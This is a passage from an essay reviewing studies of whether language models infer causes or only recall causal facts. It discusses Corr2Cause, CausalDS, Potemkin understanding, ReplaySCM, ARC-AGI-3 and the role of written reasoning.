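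Some of their other results count against the conjecture. They gave models chains such as "A causes B, B causes C" and asked whether A causes C. GPT-3 got 45% of these questions right and GPT-4 got all of them, although GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training. The researchers don't raise that doubt about another six questions, which used invented things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg" and which GPT-4 also answered correctly. Presumably no earlier text described what a Quab causes. GPT-4 may have learned the pattern of such chains from text, but applying it to unfamiliar things is a simple inference.

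Butkus and Kriegeskorte's transformer is also hard to reconcile with a general version of the conjecture, because it learned through next-token prediction to answer counterfactual questions whose answers were not in its training text.

### Causes known by name

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues took a much more favourable view in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2023). Their best-known result is on the Tübingen pairs, a collection of paired variables in which one causes the other. GPT-4 correctly identified the cause in 97% of the pairs, 13 percentage points more than the best earlier method. The earlier methods used measurements of the variables, while GPT-4 received only their names. It also answered 92% of a set of counterfactual questions correctly.

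Zečević and colleagues reply that the high score doesn't imply causal inference. One of the 108 pairs is altitude and temperature, and most people know the answer without any data. Another pairs the week of a measurement with the protein content of a cow's milk. Choosing the right direction takes little knowledge of cows, because the protein content can't affect the date. The collection's curators don't guarantee that every answer is correct. Kıcıman and colleagues also found that the models could reproduce part of the collection from memory.

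The two groups disagree more about the value of the results than about the results themselves. Kıcıman and colleagues point out that an analyst needs a causal graph before estimating an effect, and usually has to get it from human experts. A model that can supply plausible graphs is useful even if it only remembers them. To find out whether a model can do more than remember, researchers need questions that it can't answer by recalling facts.

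### Correlations between A, B and C

Jin, Liu and colleagues built such a test, Corr2Cause, in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (2023). It uses letters in place of real things. They generated causal graphs with two to six variables and worked out which variables would be correlated in each. Each of the roughly 208,000 questions gives the correlations and a proposed causal relation, which is valid only if it holds in every graph that fits those correlations.

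One item has three variables, A, B and C, and no hidden variables. A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other. The question is whether A directly causes C.

A and C must be directly linked, because nothing in the premise makes them independent, and the same is true of B and C. A and B have no direct link. That leaves four ways to draw the arrows:

| Arrows | Are A and B correlated? |
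|---|---|
| A → C → B | Yes |
| A ← C ← B | Yes |
| A ← C → B | Yes |
| A → C ← B | No |

Only the last row fits the premise, so the proposal is valid, assuming that no effects cancel out exactly. If the item had only two variables, A and B, and they were correlated, either could cause the other, so the proposal that A causes B would be invalid.

About 85% of the test proposals are invalid, so a model that always answered "invalid" would be right 85% of the time. The researchers therefore scored models by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of proposals the model called valid that really were) and recall *R* (the share of valid proposals it found):

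F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Always answering "invalid" gives an F1 of zero, and guessing each answer with equal probability gives about 20%. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 29%. The best of the 17 models, a version of BART trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, scored 33%.

Fine-tuning on the questions raised one model's score, that of RoBERTa-Large, to 95%. But the score fell to 55% when Jin and colleagues reworded the proposals, and to 68% when they renamed the variables with letters from the other end of the alphabet. They had found that certain phrases in the training questions, such as "a cause for", were associated with the right answer. The fine-tuned models had apparently learned more about the phrasing than about how to infer causes from correlations.

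Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) tested two ways of prompting models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In the first method, a single prompt described the PC algorithm, a standard procedure that generalises the steps of the example above. The algorithm finds the direct links, looks for pairs of arrows that must meet, works out which other arrows follow, and then checks the proposal. In the second method, each of these four stages had its own prompt.

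| Model | F1, one prompt | F1, four stages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64.6% | 79.8% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 66.3% | 83.8% |

These models weren't fine-tuned on the questions, so they couldn't have relied on the wording quirks that the fine-tuned models had learned. But they were given the method and only had to follow it. *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation* (Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues, 2024) had already guided five models through the steps of the same algorithm. Performance improved for all five, and the results held up when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions. A model can evidently apply a causal procedure to variables with unfamiliar names if its prompts break the work into steps.

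### A story with data attached

Stories are a more realistic test than letters, but they also let models answer from remembered facts. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) limited this problem by generating a causal graph, then having a language model write a story to fit it. The researchers added artificial data and asked questions with known answers. Results stayed stable when they changed only the story and the variable names, so the models probably weren't relying on facts about particular pairs of variables.

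One story concerns farmers who receive a subsidy for irrigating. Irrigation loosens the soil and increases erosion. The permeability of the subsoil, which nobody has measured, affects both whether farmers irrigate and how much soil they lose. A model may be asked whether the data are enough to determine the average effect of irrigation on erosion. They aren't without further assumptions, because permeability distorts the comparison between irrigated and unirrigated fields. Statisticians call the subsidy an instrument because it affects erosion only by changing whether farmers irrigate. It can help to estimate an effect, but on its own it does not determine the average effect for all fields.

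The researchers tested twelve models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Every model recovered the causal graph from the stories almost perfectly, but the models differed widely on questions with a definite right answer, which was sometimes to abstain. On the harder of two exams, GPT-6 Astra got 90% of these questions right, Claude Fable 5.1 85%, and the weakest model, Gemma 4 26B, 47%. The most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be determined from the data when it couldn't, usually because the story contained an instrumental variable.

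Recovering the graph mostly takes careful reading, since the story describes the causes. Deciding what follows from the graph requires inference, and the models differed on this. Some answered nearly every answerable question correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. A tendency to answer every question would explain this pattern as well as ignorance of the rules would. GPT-6 Astra's results make it very hard to maintain that all language models only recite causal facts, although none of these results shows how a model arrived at its answers.

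### Defining a concept and then using it

A teacher can test whether a student understands rhyme schemes by asking a few questions, because people tend to misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that a few questions may not be enough to test language models, which can misunderstand things in ways that people don't.

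To make this precise, let *f*\* be the correct way of answering every question about a concept, and let *H* be the set of ways in which people answer them, including their typical misunderstandings. A keystone set *S* is a small set of questions such that the only member of *H* that gets all of them right is *f*\*. Anyone in *H* who passes these questions therefore understands the concept. A model with answers *f* has Potemkin understanding if

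*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, but *f* ≠ *f*\*

The name comes from the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

Researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. They first asked the models to define each concept, which they treated as a question that people answer correctly only if they understand the concept. The models' definitions were correct 94% of the time. The models then had to classify examples, produce their own or edit existing ones. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. When asked to complete such a poem, it supplied a word that didn't rhyme, then correctly judged that it didn't.

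The overall Potemkin rates, counting only concepts that a model had defined correctly, were 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 each for producing and editing. The classification rate is scaled so that 1 means random guessing between two options, so 0.55 means the models were wrong about 28% of the time. The models could therefore often use the concepts, but much less reliably than their definitions suggested.

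The formal definition is also very strict, because a single wrong answer outside the keystone set makes *f* differ from *f*\*. And it depends on the assumption that people who can define a concept can also use it. Many students can define a Nash equilibrium but fail to find one, so the definition isn't a keystone for them either. Some failures may also have causes unrelated to the concept. For example, a model may fail at rhyme because rhyme depends on sound, which English spelling conveys poorly and tokens convey even less directly.

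Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, tested whether models could recognise physical concepts such as gravity from patterns in small coloured grids. GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scored about 40 points lower than people, although they could describe and recognise the same concepts in words. Examples and fine-tuning in the grid format helped little, which the researchers take as evidence that the unfamiliar format wasn't the main problem. However, a model that can't reliably see which squares form a falling object will fail regardless of what it has learned about gravity. All the models in these two studies are from 2024 or early 2025.

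Models can also make successful choices while explaining wrongly why they work. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had language models improve a system in repeated attempts and explain each change. The models chose settings for a compiler, which turns a program into machine instructions, and, in a separate task, for training a machine-learning model. With the compiler, their choices tended to succeed while their explanations named the wrong mechanism, a gap of 31 percentage points. With the training settings, the explanations were right more often than the choices succeeded, by 30 points.

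Chacón Sartori attributes the reversal to how much of each system's workings the models could observe, but doesn't claim to have isolated this as the cause. The study covered only two domains, so other differences between the tasks could explain the reversal. The compiler result resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of how it added two numbers. Evidently, a model that explains a mechanism wrongly won't necessarily fail.

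### Rules that nobody states

*ReplaySCM* (2026) gives the model the results of interventions, and the model has to infer the rules that produced them. The tests so far give it the causes, the correlations or the name of a concept. Each of the 1,300 items in *ReplaySCM* describes a small system of true-or-false variables, all of them visible. The model has to write a logical rule for every variable that has causes in the system. A program then runs these rules on the interventions the model was shown and on others it was not.

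An invented example shows why the unseen interventions matter. Suppose a village pays tribute depending on whether raiders are near and whether its barn is full, and a model sees the first three results:

| Raiders near | Barn full | Tribute paid |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | Not shown |

Both the rule "raiders and a full barn" and the rule "tribute when the two answers match" fit every case the model has seen. The second rule wrongly predicts tribute in the last row, which was held out, so a model that learned it would fail there.

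The model did much better when the prompt already contained a valid set of rules and the task was to find another, so editing a causal model is easier than inferring one from the results of interventions. A language model whose rules work under new interventions has at least found something it can apply beyond the examples, which is a stricter requirement than naming the right cause.

ARC-AGI-3 goes further by making the model choose the interventions itself. It consists of simple grid games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does and what counts as winning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, people can solve all the games. The best model at the launch in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% by the foundation's revised figures. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published that September, the foundation reports a score of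 62.7% on its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

This is good evidence that a current model can work out unfamiliar rules by trying things and then act on them, because it would be difficult to get such a score by recalling facts about the particular games. But the model could have reached the goal with either a complete set of rules or rules of thumb that would fail once the game changed, as the taxi models failed after a few detours. To tell which it used, researchers would have to ask it what would happen after moves it never made, or intervene on its activations.

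The harness also affects the score. On the same day, the foundation reported 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on another harness, which used OpenAI-designed features to manage the text the model keeps from earlier in the game. The model was the same, so the rest of the improvement must have come from the setup. Some of what a model has learned about a game may therefore be in its record of play, and examining only its weights and its activations at one moment would give an incomplete picture.

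### Mechanisms worked out in writing

Many recent models reason at length in writing before they answer. A model asked about the valley whose crop rots within a day might write that nobody can store the crop, so bandits have little to steal, so the villagers have little need of a protector, so kings there will be weak. Its weights may contain no rule linking perishable crops to weak kings. Each step could come from a separate association, connected to the others only by the written text.

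Writing seems to make it much easier for models to join facts. It usually helped with the separate facts about Russ and Hay, and in Corr2Cause models did well when the text included the rules and each intermediate result.

But a model may write down a mechanism and then fail to use it. *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding* (Yamin, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o and two other models from 2024 on short stories with known causes. In one story, a stressful job leads to lack of sleep, which makes the main character unusually cheerful, which improves her thinking, so the job does lead to happiness. When a story contradicted ordinary expectations like this, GPT-4o often answered according to those expectations instead of the story. It also made more mistakes when the story mentioned effects before causes. Asking it to reason step by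 step didn't solve either problem.

The researchers then had GPT-4o write out the story's whole causal graph and used a simple program to read the answers from it. Accuracy was nearly as high for the surprising stories as for the ordinary ones, so GPT-4o could evidently extract the right causes. But when it received both its graph and the original story and had to answer by itself, the improvement disappeared for stories told in reverse order. The model didn't rely on the graph, even though it was correct. Yamin and colleagues suspect that seeing the story again led the model back to its shortcut.

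People who doubt that written reasoning counts as learning a mechanism can point to cases like this. They can add that the text is gone once the conversation ends, so the model has to work out the perishable crop again the next time. If it answers quickly, without writing out its reasoning, it may still put a castle in the valley. Principled understanding, as Beckmann and Queloz define it, requires a compact circuit that links the facts rather than a chain of separately remembered steps.

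The opposing view is that training only has to give the model the ability to derive the mechanism when it needs it, as people derive the less obvious consequences of what they know. Once the model has written that bandits have little to steal, that sentence can affect everything it later writes about tribute, walls and armies. The sentence is then a single source for many inferences, as the reuse argument requires, although that source is in the text the model has written.

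This view implies a simpler test than changing activations. An experimenter could stop the model partway, change "the crop rots within a day" to "the crop keeps for years" throughout the text, and let the model continue. If the model is using what it wrote, it should now predict granaries, raids and a stronger king. If it still predicts a weak king, the written steps didn't produce the answer. The experimenter should repeat this with invented crops and customs, because the edited sentence could otherwise just cue a familiar story.

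Which view is right depends partly on why someone is asking. If a user wants a correct answer about an unfamiliar valley, it matters little whether the model stored the mechanism or worked it out in writing, as long as the written steps really determine the answer. The distinction matters to a researcher who hopes to find everything the model knows about kings in one part of its activations, because some of that knowledge may not exist until the model writes it. This seems to be the case with unit conversion in Qwen3.
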